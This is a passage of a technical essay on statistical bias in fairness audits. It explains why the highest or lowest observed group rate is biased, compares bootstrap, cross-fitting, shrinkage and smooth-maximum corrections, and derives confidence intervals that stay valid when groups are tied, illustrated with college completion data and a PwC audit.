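McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, in *Fairness Theatre*. They built a model that predicts which new students will complete their programme, so that advisers can contact the others. They tested six ways of making its predictions fairer without changing the model. One of their measures was the true positive rate, the share of successful students whom the model had predicted to succeed. Before any adjustment, it was 96.6% for women, 93.1% for men and 66.7% for students whose gender was recorded as unknown.

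The last group had only 42 of the 42,138 students in the test data. Its published rates imply that 18 of the 42 were successful and that the model recognised 12 of those 18. Leaving out these 18 students reduces the max-min gap by gender from 30 points to 3.5 and raises the ratio from 0.69 to 0.96. A rule that allowed auditors to exclude groups below 2% of the data would let the college report the 3.5-point gap and the 0.96 ratio.

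The low rate is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the model recognised successful students in this group as often as it did successful men, it would find 12 or fewer out of 18 only about once in 1,000 samples. The study compared nine groups by gender, age and residency, so one of them was bound to look worst, but multiplying by nine to allow for that still gives a probability below 1%. A 95% interval for the group's true rate runs from about 41% to 87%, so the size of the disadvantage is very uncertain, but even the top of the interval is below the men's rate. McConvey and colleagues also calculated bootstrap intervals. In three of the four methods that left the overall error pattern roughly intact, the group's interval did not overlap with those for men and women.

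Data that provide strong evidence of a large disparity can still be almost useless for deciding which method reduces it. Three of the six methods raised the group's rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student.

The study also shows why a group's size is a poor guide to whether it needs help. Two of the methods assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. When students were grouped by residency, the smallest group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often than for domestic students (91.6% against 75.6%). Both methods widened this gap. One raised the share of unsuccessful international students wrongly predicted to succeed from 56% to 77%, so fewer struggling students would have come to an adviser's attention.

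Waiting for more data, as the US Guidelines suggest, would help little here. The college's records covered 15 years and 168,550 new students, of whom only 154 had an unknown gender. The researchers could have tested the model on all 154 by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest, which would have given them more than three times as many cases. But the category combines non-binary students, students who chose "Other" or preferred not to answer, and students whose gender was never recorded. Even if the category's rate were measured precisely, the rate for some of these students could be much lower.

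## Can the bias be removed?

A good correction would subtract a lot from the highest observed rate when the groups' true rates are tied, and nothing when one group's true rate is clearly the highest. The data often don't show which case applies, and no correction removes the bias in every case. For observed success rates, this can be proved in a few lines.

### Why every estimator is biased somewhere

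Take two groups whose sizes, $n_1$ and $n_2$, the auditor fixes before collecting the data. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the numbers of successes. An estimator is any rule that turns these counts into a number, $T(x_1, x_2)$. Its average over repeated samples is

$$E[T] = \sum_{x_1=0}^{n_1}\sum_{x_2=0}^{n_2} T(x_1,x_2)\binom{n_1}{x_1}s_1^{x_1}(1-s_1)^{n_1-x_1}\binom{n_2}{x_2}s_2^{x_2}(1-s_2)^{n_2-x_2}.$$

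For any estimator $T$, the expected value is a polynomial in the true rates $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $T$ were unbiased, this polynomial would equal $\max(s_1, s_2)$ for every pair of rates. When $s_2$ is fixed at 1/2, the maximum is 1/2 for every $s_1$ between 0 and 1/2, so the polynomial would have to be constant over that range. A polynomial in $s_1$ that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so it would still be 1/2 at $s_1 = 1$, where the maximum is 1. Therefore, no estimator is unbiased for all true rates.

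The same argument applies to the min-max ratio. When $s_2 = 1/2$ and $s_1 \le 1/2$, the true ratio is $2s_1$. A polynomial that equals $2s_1$ on this range equals it everywhere, so it would give 2 at $s_1 = 1$, where the true ratio is 1/2.

When all groups have the same success rate, the true gap is zero, so an estimate of the gap that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero in every sample. Any useful estimator must therefore either overstate the gap on average in this case or sometimes report a negative gap. Likewise, an estimated ratio that never exceeds 1 is too low on average when the groups are equal, unless it always equals 1.

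An unbiased estimator is also impossible when the errors are normal. Blumenthal and Cohen proved this for two means in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means* (1968), where they also compared the bias and mean squared error of five estimators. Van Hasselt cites a 1985 proof for any number of options and a wider class of distributions.

*Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2009) proves that the problem persists in large samples. The paper uses the near-tie device described earlier, in which the gap between the true rates stays a fixed number of standard errors as the sample grows. An estimator is "locally asymptotically unbiased" if its limiting error, measured in standard errors, averages zero for every such gap. No estimator of the maximum has this property around a tie.

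The proof replaces the large-sample problem with a simpler one that has one normally distributed observation per group. The average of any estimator is then a smooth function of the true means, because the normal curve spreads each observation over a range of values. The maximum has a kink where the means are equal, so no estimator's average can equal it for all values of the true means. The theorem covers any procedure that uses the data, including multi-step corrections and resampling methods.

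Doss and Sethuraman (1989) show in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate* that if a quantity has no unbiased estimator, any sequence of estimators whose bias tends to zero has variance that tends to infinity. Hirano and Porter stress that this happens at every possible true value, including those far from any tie.

With binomial samples of fixed size, no choice of estimator makes the bias arbitrarily small for all true success rates. The expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in those rates, with its degree limited by the group sizes, and a limit of such polynomials is also a polynomial. The maximum of the rates is not a polynomial, so it cannot be such a limit.

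### Subtracting the bias of a tie

These results rule out a perfect correction, but a partial one may still help. The simplest is to assume that all groups have the same true rate and subtract $c(G)$ standard errors from the highest observed rate. For two groups of 500 that both have a true rate of 10%, subtracting 0.76 percentage points removes the bias.

If one group clearly leads, the highest observed rate has almost no bias, and the correction makes it 0.76 points too low. The error can be larger with more groups. With ten groups of 500, the analyst subtracts 2.1 points. If only two of the ten are tied and the others are far behind, the actual bias is 0.76 points, so the corrected rate is 1.3 points too low.

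For the max-min gap, the same method often gives impossible values. When two groups are equal, subtracting the average observed gap leaves a negative number in about 57% of samples. Replacing these negative numbers with zero brings back 30% of the original bias.

### Bootstrap correction

The analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate the bias from the data. This involves finding the highest group rate in each bootstrap sample and averaging these maxima. The average is usually above the highest observed rate. The difference is the estimated bias, which the analyst subtracts from the highest observed rate.

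At a full tie, this removes too little. Each observed rate is the true rate $s$ plus a sampling error with variance $\mathrm{SE}^2$. Each bootstrap rate is an observed rate plus a second, independent error of about the same size. Measured from $s$, the bootstrap rates therefore have a variance of $2\,\mathrm{SE}^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{SE}$. Since the average maximum of tied groups is proportional to the standard deviation,

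$$E[\text{highest observed rate}] \approx s + c(G)\,\mathrm{SE},$$

$$E[\text{highest bootstrap rate}] \approx s + \sqrt{2}\,c(G)\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

The estimated bias is the difference, which averages $(\sqrt{2}-1)\,c(G)\,\mathrm{SE}$, or 41% of the actual bias. This share doesn't depend on the number of tied groups or their sizes, because resampling doubles the variance of every group's rate. For two groups of 500 with a true rate of 10%, the correction lowers the bias from 0.76 to 0.44 percentage points.

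The bootstrap underestimates the bias because the observed rates differ by chance even when the true rates are equal. The bootstrap samples therefore come from groups whose rates differ, which makes the bias smaller.

An analyst can repeat the correction by using the bootstrap to estimate the bias of the corrected rate and subtracting that too, but this reduces the bias only slowly. At a full tie, one round leaves 59% of the original bias, two rounds leave 49% and three leave 44%.

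The ordinary bootstrap corrects the bias fairly well when the true rates are not nearly tied. With two groups of equal size, the remaining bias is close to zero when the true rates differ by one standard error. For wider gaps, the bootstrap overcorrects, but never by more than about 0.07 standard errors.

Berman and colleagues use a different bootstrap correction for the selective error, the amount by which the top group's observed rate exceeds its own true rate. In each bootstrap sample, they compare the top group's rate with that group's rate in the original data. At a two-way tie, this removes 71% ($1/\sqrt{2}$) of the bias, compared with 41% for the correction aimed at the highest true rate.

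Statisticians have also modified the bootstrap itself, for example by drawing samples smaller than the original. In the simulations of Berman and colleagues, some versions of this method made the estimate far too low. With 100 people, their smallest setting draws only seven at a time, so the errors in the new samples are almost four times as large as those in the original. At a tie, the method then subtracts about three times the bias. Other modified bootstraps first test whether the top two groups differ, and treat them as tied if the test finds no clear difference. These methods are right in large samples both at a tie and far from one, but near a tie the result depends on the threshold for the test.

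### Cross-fitting

The bias arises because the analyst uses the same data to pick the group with the highest rate and to estimate that rate. Cross-fitting separates these two steps. The analyst splits the data into halves, finds the group with the highest rate in the first half, and measures that group's rate in the second. The analyst then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two estimates.

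To find the bias, let $w_g$ be the probability that group $g$ has the highest rate in the half that selects. The other half gives an unbiased estimate of the selected group's true rate, so

$$E[\text{cross-fitted rate}] = \sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g s_g \le \max_g s_g.$$

The estimate's average is a weighted average of the true rates, so it cannot exceed the highest true rate. If all the true rates are equal, the estimate is unbiased. Otherwise, it is too low on average whenever a group with a true rate below the highest has some chance of being selected. This is Theorem 3 in van Hasselt's paper.

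For two groups of equal size whose true rates differ by $c$ standard errors, the shortfall is $c\,\Phi(-c/2)$ standard errors. It peaks at 0.34 standard errors when $c$ is about 1.5. With two groups of 500 and true rates near 10%, the peak shortfall is nearly half a percentage point.

Splitting the data into more parts reduces the shortfall. In ten-fold cross-fitting, the analyst selects the group on nine-tenths of the data, measures it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for all ten parts. But even if selection used all the data, the group with the lower true rate would sometimes have the higher observed rate and be selected. The shortfall is therefore at least the average regret, $c\,\Phi(-c/\sqrt{2})$. Once the gap exceeds about 0.87 standard errors, this is larger than the upward bias of the highest observed rate, so every version of cross-fitting is more biased than no correction.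 This illustrates van Hasselt's Theorem 4, which establishes that such settings exist.

Cross-fitting also adds variance. At a two-way tie, a single split has twice the mean squared error of the highest observed rate, because only half the data measure the selected group. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results reduces the error to $1 + 1/\pi$ times that of the highest observed rate, which is still 32% higher. The increase remains because the two results are positively correlated, as Waltz and Okhrin (2022) point out in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*. An unbiased estimate can therefore be less accurate than the highest observed rate.

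The best split depends on the problem. Van Hasselt simulated 300,000 website visitors divided equally among 30, 300 or 3,000 advertisements, with true click rates spaced evenly from 2% to 5%. The highest observed click rate was the most accurate estimate of the highest true rate with 30 advertisements, but the least accurate with 3,000. One of the best methods with 3,000 reversed the usual proportions by selecting advertisements using a single visitor to each and measuring their click rates on all the other visitors. This selection is almost random, so the estimate was about 1.3 percentage points too low, but its error stayed the same however many advertisements there were. Selecting on a fifth or a tenth of the data and measuring on the rest worked well in all three cases.

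For a max-min gap, cross-fitting makes the highest rate too low and the lowest too high, so on average it understates a real disparity. It can also produce a negative gap when the group that led in one half trails in the other. The observed gap is too large on average, so it is useful to report both. Van Hasselt recommends comparing the two kinds of estimate, since close agreement suggests both are accurate, but warns against simply averaging them.

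Rajkumar suggests cross-fitting the min-max ratio by finding the highest and lowest groups in most of the data and computing their ratio in the rest. This removes the selection effect, but dividing by a noisy rate creates a new bias. For two groups of 500 with a true rate of 10%, the true ratio is 1, but a two-way split gives an average of about 1.04. With ten parts, each group has only 50 people in the part used to compute the ratio, and the average is about 1.26. Occasionally the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

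### Shrinkage and weighted averages

Shrinkage moves every group's rate towards the average of all the groups. In the version that Berman and colleagues test, the adjusted rate of group $g$ is

$$\hat v_g = a_g \hat p_g + (1-a_g)\bar p, \qquad a_g = \frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}_g^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the observed rates and $\hat\tau^2$ estimates how much the true rates vary between groups. The analyst can estimate it by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the part that sampling error would explain. If sampling error explains all the variation, $\hat\tau^2$ is zero and every group gets the average rate. If the groups differ by much more than chance would produce, $a_g$ is close to 1 and the rates barely change. The analyst then reports the highest adjusted rate.

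Shrinkage works best with many groups that plausibly resemble one another. With few groups, the estimate of $\hat\tau^2$ is poor. Shrinkage also underestimates the success rate of a top group that really is far ahead of the rest.

In a fairness audit, shrinkage can hide harm to a small group, because small groups' rates have large standard errors and are adjusted the most. In the Ontario college data discussed earlier, shrinkage would raise the true positive rate for students of unknown gender from 66.7% to about 73% and leave the rates for women and men almost unchanged. The gap would fall from 30 to 23 points simply because the group is small, even though its low rate was unlikely to be due to chance.

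Another approach is to average the observed rates, giving more weight to the groups that are more likely to be the highest. The weighted estimator, as Waltz and Okhrin describe it, uses

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat w_g\,\hat p_g,$$

where $\hat w_g$ is the probability that group $g$ would come out on top if each group's rate varied normally around its observed value. Two groups with the same observed rate and sample size get equal weights, while a clear leader gets nearly all the weight. The bias of this estimator lies between those of two-way cross-fitting and the highest observed rate.

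Waltz and Okhrin propose a simpler rule based on a significance test. The analyst compares every group with the leader, the group with the highest observed rate, drops those that are significantly lower, and averages the rest. A lower significance level keeps more groups and gives a lower estimate. At a level of 50%, only the leader remains, so the estimate is the highest observed rate. They tried the rule on two normal variables with 100 observations each. When the true averages were equal, it had a lower mean squared error than either the highest observed average or cross-fitting. When they were far apart, the highest observed average was the best choice.

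A Bayesian average can make the bias worse. The analyst calculates how plausible each set of true rates is, given the data, and then averages the highest rate in each set, weighted by plausibility. For two large tied groups, if the analyst starts by treating every true rate as equally plausible, this estimate is on average 0.80 standard errors too high, compared with 0.56 for the highest observed rate. Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), in *Estimation of the Larger Translation Parameter*, likewise note that an alternative estimator with good theoretical properties has a larger bias than the plain maximum. In very small samples, the Bayesian average can be less biased than the highest observed rate. For two groups of two people with a true rate of 1/2, van Hasselt calculates a Bayesian average of 0.658, which is closer to the truth than the highest observed rate's average of 0.6875.

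The next table compares the corrections for two groups of equal size, using the normal approximation. Bias is measured relative to the highest true rate, in standard errors of one group's rate. The last column gives the mean squared error when the two true rates are equal, divided by the mean squared error of the highest observed rate.

| Method | Bias at a tie | Gap of 1 standard error | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 | Mean squared error at a tie |
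|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest observed rate | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Subtract the tie bias | 0 | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.56 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary bootstrap correction | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Cross-fitting with two halves | 0 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.20 | 1.32 |
| Shrinkage | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.67 |
| Weighted estimator | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.85 |
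| Average of groups not significantly below the leader (5% level) | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.22 | 0.72 |

The two methods with no bias at a tie give estimates that are far too low when the gap is one standard error. The bootstrap and the weighted estimator are nearly right at that gap. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the analyst expects a tie or a small but real difference.

### The smooth maximum

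Rajkumar takes a different route and replaces the maximum with a function that has no kink:

$$M_\alpha(a_1, \dots, a_G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{\alpha a_g}\right).$$

When the setting $\alpha > 0$ is large, the highest rate dominates the sum and $M_\alpha$ is close to the ordinary maximum. Negating the rates, applying the function, and negating the result gives a smooth minimum. Dividing the smooth minimum by the smooth maximum gives a smooth version of the min-max ratio.

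The slope of $M_\alpha$ with respect to group $g$'s rate is

$$\frac{\partial M_\alpha}{\partial a_g} = \frac{e^{\alpha a_g}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha a_j}}.$$

These slopes are positive and add up to 1. If one group clearly leads, its slope is almost 1 and the others are almost 0. If all groups are tied, each slope is $1/G$. Unlike the ordinary maximum, the smooth maximum is differentiable everywhere, including at ties, so the standard delta method applies and gives a normal limit for any fixed $\alpha$.

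Raising $\alpha$ as the sample grows brings the function closer to the true maximum, but it also makes the function more sharply curved near a tie, which makes the delta method less accurate. At a tie, the curvature is proportional to $\alpha$. The squared errors in the observed rates are of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the total sample size, so the curvature adds a term of order $\alpha/N$. To compare this term with the sampling error, we multiply it by $\sqrt N$. The result, $\alpha/\sqrt N$, disappears in large samples only if $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. If $\alpha$ grows faster, the estimate again has the skewed distribution of the ordinary maximum.

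The price is a systematic error at ties. When all $G$ groups have the true rate $s$, the sum contains $G$ equal terms, and

$$M_\alpha(s, \dots, s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(G e^{\alpha s}\right) = s + \frac{\ln G}{\alpha}.$$

Even if we knew the true rates exactly, the smooth maximum would be too high by $\ln(G)/\alpha$. Rajkumar's simulation has a million applications in two equal groups with a true rate of 10%, and the limit on $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. With $\alpha$ at that limit, the smooth maximum of the true rates is 0.07 percentage points too high. The bias of the highest observed rate is 0.024 percentage points, about a third as much.

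As the sample grows, the excess $\ln(G)/\alpha$ shrinks more slowly than the standard error, because $\alpha$ must grow more slowly than $\sqrt N$. It eventually exceeds any given number of standard errors.

Smoothing increases the upward bias in estimating the highest true rate, whatever the true rates are. The sum in the smooth maximum includes the term for the highest observed rate plus other positive terms, so the smooth maximum is always above the ordinary maximum of the same rates.

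The effect can be large in an audit of ordinary size. Suppose two groups of 500 both have a true rate of 10%, and the analyst sets $\alpha$ to $\sqrt N$, which is about 32 for $N = 1000$. The smooth maximum of the true rates is then 12.2% and the smooth minimum is 7.8%. Their ratio is 0.64, although the true ratio is 1 and the ordinary observed ratio averages 0.86. An analyst who ran a significance test on the smooth ratio would conclude in nearly every sample that it is below 0.8, even though the groups have equal true rates.

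Subtracting $\ln(G)/\alpha$ would remove the smooth maximum's excess when all groups are tied. But when one group clearly leads, the smooth maximum is already close to the highest rate, so the subtraction would make it too low by about $\ln(G)/\alpha$. Subtracting the tie bias has the same problem. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the adjusted smooth maximum approaches the plain average of all the groups' rates.

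Rajkumar acknowledges that lowering $\alpha$ means "changing the goalpost". Smoothing restores the normal distribution, but centres it on the smooth ratio of the true rates instead of the ratio that the fairness metric defines. The simulated histograms are centred on the smooth ratio of the true rates too, so they do not show the difference between the two ratios.

### Which correction works best?

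Berman and colleagues compared most of these methods, though not the smooth maximum. In their main simulation, they divided 20 to 100 people equally between two versions of a product and drew each person's outcome from a normal distribution. They measured the gap between the versions by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the true averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. They ran each setting 20,000 times. The table lists the methods they recommend for reducing average bias and regret.

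| Cohen's $d$ | Error relative to the selected version's true average | Error relative to the best true average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Always zero |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | No correction |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Regret depends only on which group the analyst picks, so a correction that doesn't change the pick doesn't change the regret. Methods that use only half the data to pick a group choose the wrong one more often. An organisation that only needs to identify the best or worst group should therefore use all its data to do so, even if it then needs a different method to estimate that group's rate.

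These recommendations do not carry over directly to larger samples. The bias depends on the gap in standard errors, which is $d\sqrt n$ for groups of $n$ people. In the simulation, each version had between 10 and 50 people, so $d = 0.2$ meant a gap of 0.6 to 1.4 standard errors, where the bootstrap correction is nearly unbiased. With 500 people per group, the same $d$ is a gap of 4.5 standard errors, and the highest observed rate needs no correction, even though the table recommends one for $d = 0.2$.

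Berman and colleagues repeated the two-version simulation with binary outcomes, the kind fairness metrics use, starting from success rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The rankings by bias and mean squared error hardly changed.

They also simulated tests with 2 to 10 versions, modelled on data from Optimizely, a company that runs online experiments. Each test had 5,700 visitors and a baseline success rate of 63.3%. 82% of the versions had no effect, and the effects of the others had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. With few versions, cross-fitting had the smallest bias and shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error. As the number of versions grew, shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive on bias, and the bootstrap's mean squared error fell below that of shrinkage.

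All of these simulations divided people equally between the versions. A company running an experiment can do that, but an auditor usually cannot choose the sizes of the applicant groups. The simulations therefore do not test the case in which a very small group produces most of the bias, or show how often shrinkage would hide a real disadvantage in such a group.

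## How can a confidence interval stay valid when groups are tied?

The usual confidence interval for the highest group rate is the top group's observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For PwC's audit, this gives 85.1% to 87.3%. When groups are tied, the interval's true coverage depends on how many are tied.

Suppose $G$ equally large groups have the same true rate $s$. The interval contains $s$ exactly when the highest observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it. One group's observed rate is less than 1.96 standard errors above $s$ with probability 0.975, so all $G$ rates are with probability $0.975^G$. In a few of those samples, every rate is more than 1.96 standard errors below $s$, and the interval is too low. This happens with probability $0.025^G$. Therefore

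$$\text{coverage} = 0.975^G - 0.025^G.$$

For two tied groups, the interval's coverage is 0.950625 − 0.000625, or exactly 95%. It falls to 88% for five groups, 78% for ten and 60% for twenty.

With two tied groups, the interval around the higher observed rate has 95% coverage even if the groups differ in size. Reversing the sign of both groups' errors keeps the magnitudes the same but gives the other group the higher observed rate. Each group's error exceeds 1.96 of its standard errors, in either direction, in 5% of samples, and by this symmetry that group has the higher observed rate in half of them. Each group therefore causes a miss in 2.5% of samples, for a total of 5%.

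With two groups of equal size, however, nearly all of the intervals that miss are too high. This matters to an auditor who reports only a lower limit. A nominal 95% lower limit for the highest rate, set 1.645 standard errors below the top observed rate, is correct in $0.95^G$ of samples when $G$ groups are tied, which is 90% for two groups and 77% for five.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) simulated a similar problem using estimates from a job-training experiment at 13 US sites. The ordinary 95% interval for the site with the highest estimated effect covered that site's true effect only about 80% of the time.

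That figure is for the selected site's own effect, not the highest true effect among all the sites. The first methods below target the highest true rate.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An analyst might instead find the highest group rate in each bootstrap sample and report the middle 95% of these maxima. When groups are tied, this "percentile" interval has even lower coverage than the ordinary interval.

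Take two tied groups of equal size and measure all errors in standard errors. Over repeated real samples, the error of the highest rate is $\max(Z_1, Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. In the bootstrap samples, the groups start from their observed rates, which differ by some chance gap $c$. The error relative to the highest observed rate is then

$$\max(Z_1^*,\; Z_2^* - c),$$

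where the stars mark errors from resampling. The two distributions match only if $c = 0$, but for tied groups $c$ averages 1.13. More data shrink this gap in percentage points, but they shrink the standard error just as fast. The bootstrap therefore treats a chance gap as a real one at every sample size.

Fang and Santos prove that this failure is general. Suppose the basic estimates, here the group rates, are normally distributed in large samples and the bootstrap works for them. Then the ordinary bootstrap is consistent for a function of those estimates if and only if the function is fully differentiable at the true values. The larger of two averages is one of their examples. Their theorem also implies that the ordinary bootstrap fails whenever the function's estimate has a limiting distribution that isn't normal.

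At a full tie, we can calculate the percentile interval's coverage exactly in the large-sample limit. The interval contains $s$ if the share of bootstrap maxima below $s$ is between 0.025 and 0.975. That share is

$$\prod_{g=1}^{G} \Phi\left(\frac{s - \hat p_g}{\mathrm{SE}_g}\right).$$

Each factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because it is a normal distribution function evaluated at a variable with that same distribution. The coverage is therefore the probability that the product of $G$ independent uniform numbers is between 0.025 and 0.975. This product shrinks quickly as $G$ grows.

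| Tied groups | Ordinary 95% interval | Percentile bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 31% |
| 10 | 78% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 60% | almost 0 |

The bootstrap does so badly because, as noted earlier, it adds the bias a second time.

### A simple interval that is valid with or without ties

A valid interval does not require knowing which groups are tied. Its upper limit is the highest of the groups' one-sided upper bounds. Each group's bound $U_g$ is at least as high as the group's true rate in 97.5% of samples. In large groups, this bound is the observed rate plus 1.96 standard errors. The resulting limit is valid for the highest true rate, with no correction for the number of groups.

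To prove this, let $j$ be a group with the highest true rate. Which group that is does not depend on the sample. If $U_j$ is at least $s_j$, then

$$\max_g U_g \ge U_j \ge s_j = \max_g s_g.$$

The upper limit can therefore fail only when group $j$'s own bound fails, which happens in at most 2.5% of samples. The proof holds for groups of any size, even if they overlap.

Lower bounds need a correction. When all groups have the same true rate, the highest lower bound is wrong if any group's bound is wrong. If each lower bound $L_g$ exceeds its group's true rate in 2.5% of samples and the groups are independent, this happens with probability $1 - 0.975^G$, or 12% for five groups. Calculating each independent group's bound at the higher confidence level $0.975^{1/G}$ corrects this. All $G$ bounds then hold together in 97.5% of samples, and when they do, the highest is at most the highest true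 rate. For overlapping groups, an error probability of $0.025/G$ for each bound keeps the overall error probability at or below 2.5%.

For five groups, the corrected level is 99.5%, which means 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.96. PwC's audit gives these bounds:

| Group | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 86.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| White | 86.2% | **85.6%** | 86.6% |
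| Black or African American | 83.2% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 80.3% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Asian | 70.3% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

The 95% interval for the highest true rate runs from 85.6% to 87.3%. It is narrower than the ordinary interval of 85.1% to 87.3%, even though it includes a correction. The ordinary interval uses only data on applicants of two or more races. The corrected interval takes its lower limit from the much larger group of White applicants, because the highest true rate can't be lower than theirs.

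For the lowest true rate, the upper bound needs the correction instead of the lower bound. A developer can state that every group's accuracy is at least the lowest of the groups' uncorrected lower bounds. To state that some group's accuracy is below a given level, the developer needs corrected upper bounds.

The uncorrected bounds also give a lower limit for the min-max ratio. In PwC's audit, the lowest lower bound is 69.8% and the highest upper bound is 87.3%. Each bound fails in at most 2.5% of samples, so dividing the first by the second shows with 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 0.80, just below the observed 0.81.

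Very small groups make the upper limit almost useless. In the city's example, three of the four people in one group succeeded, which gives an exact binomial upper bound of 99.4% for that group's true rate. The highest true rate in the audit could therefore be as high as 99.4%, however large the other groups are.

### Resampling methods that look for ties

The simple interval is wider than necessary for 95% coverage. With five equally large groups, its coverage is 97.5% when all are tied and 97% when one is far ahead. Several methods are designed to bring coverage closer to 95% by adapting the bootstrap to possible ties.

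Subsampling, one of the modified bootstraps, repeatedly draws $m$ people from the original $n$. Standard errors are larger in these smaller samples, so a chance gap of $c$ standard errors between groups in the full sample is only $c\sqrt{m/n}$ standard errors in a subsample. The analyst subtracts the original maximum from each new one, multiplies the differences by $\sqrt{m/n}$ to return them to the original scale, and uses their quantiles to build the interval. The method is consistent if $m$ grows to infinity while $m/n$ shrinks to zero.

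That condition barely narrows the choice of $m$ for a given audit. Berman and colleagues tried $m = N^{0.45}$ and $m = N^{0.95}$, where $N$ is the total sample size. With 100 people, these give resamples of 7 and 79. A resample of 79 leaves 89% of the chance gap, so the method barely differs from the ordinary bootstrap. A resample of 7 leaves only 26%, but it shrinks real gaps by the same proportion, so a true gap of three standard errors looks like a gap of 0.8 standard errors.

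Another approach is to test for a tie first. If the gap between the top two observed rates, divided by its standard error, is below a cutoff, the analyst uses the distribution of the maximum of two normal variables. Otherwise, the analyst uses the normal distribution for the leader's rate. The cutoff must rise with the sample size, because a fixed cutoff of 1.96 would miss 5% of exact ties however large the sample. But it must rise more slowly than $\sqrt n$ so that the test eventually detects any real gap.

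Fang and Santos propose a closely related method. The bootstrap correctly estimates the errors in the group rates, but not the directional derivative that turns them into an error in the maximum. Their remedy is to estimate the derivative separately. For group rates, the steps are:

1. Keep the leader and every group whose observed rate is within the cutoff of the leader's.
2. Resample the data and calculate each kept group's error, $\hat p_g^* - \hat p_g$.
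3. Record the largest of these errors, and repeat many times.
4. Subtract the 97.5% and 2.5% quantiles of the recorded errors from the highest observed rate to get the lower and upper limits.

Two groups of 500 with observed rates of 11% and 10.5% count as tied. The interval then runs from 7.9% to 12.4%, extending 2.24 standard errors below 11% but only about 1.00 above it. The ordinary interval would run from 8.3% to 13.7%.

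Hong and Li's version needs no test for ties. It multiplies each bootstrap error by a large factor, adds the result to the group's observed rate, and divides the change in the maximum by the same factor. Berman and colleagues use a factor of $N^{1/4}$ in their simulations. For 1,000 people, this makes the errors 5.6 times as large, so chance gaps between groups are 5.6 times smaller relative to the errors. The analyst must choose this factor instead of a cutoff, and the same trade-off applies.

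### Pointwise and uniform validity

All these resampling methods have the right coverage in large samples if the true rates stay fixed. The guarantee is pointwise. For any fixed set of true rates, coverage approaches 95% as the groups grow, but how large the groups must be depends on the rates. A uniform guarantee is stronger. It gives one sample size beyond which coverage is close to 95% or higher for every set of true rates. Writing $P_s$ for probabilities when the true rates are $s$, the two guarantees are

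$$\text{pointwise: } \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_s(\text{covers}) \ge 0.95 \text{ for each } s,$$

$$\text{uniform: } \liminf_{n\to\infty}\, \inf_s P_s(\text{covers}) \ge 0.95.$$

An auditor who doesn't know the gap between the top two groups needs the uniform guarantee. For example, with two groups of 500, the cutoff Berman and colleagues use for the estimated derivative, $\sqrt{\ln n}$, is about 2.5 standard errors of the difference. If the true rates differ by three standard errors of a single group's rate, or 2.1 standard errors of the difference, the method will usually treat the groups as tied and set the upper limit only one standard error above the highest observed rate.

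But with a gap this wide, the highest observed rate behaves like an ordinary group rate, which is more than one standard error too low in 16% of samples. Including the samples in which the method does detect the gap, its coverage is about 83%. With 50,000 people per group, the same low coverage occurs at a gap of about 0.4 percentage points instead of 4. Coverage reaches 95% for any fixed gap as the groups grow, but at any group size there is a smaller gap at which it is still near 83%.

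In this example, the extra errors come from the upper limit. Fang and Santos show that tests of whether a quantity exceeds a given value keep their stated error rate near a tie if the directional derivative is subadditive. The maximum meets this condition because, when two lists are added entry by entry, the largest entry in the result is never more than the sum of the lists' largest entries. An auditor can therefore use these tests to get a lower limit for the highest true rate, and take the upper limit from the groups' uncorrected upper bounds, which are valid with or without ties.

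### The adaptive empirical likelihood interval

Berman and colleagues developed a method that uses a test for ties but depends less on its result. For each candidate value $\theta$ of the highest true rate, it measures how badly the data fit that value. An ordinary likelihood assumes a distribution for the data, whereas an empirical likelihood reweights the observed outcomes. For successes and failures, the two agree, and the misfit from setting group $g$'s true rate to $\theta$ is

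$$D_g(\theta) = 2n_g\left[\hat p_g \ln\frac{\hat p_g}{\theta} + (1-\hat p_g)\ln\frac{1-\hat p_g}{1-\theta}\right].$$

For the highest rate to equal $\theta$, at least one group must have a rate of exactly $\theta$, and no group can have a higher one. The method tries each group $k$ in that role, adds the misfit from lowering any other group that is above $\theta$, and keeps the smallest total:

$$D(\theta) = \min_k\left[D_k(\theta) + \sum_{j \ne k,\; \hat p_j > \theta} D_j(\theta)\right].$$

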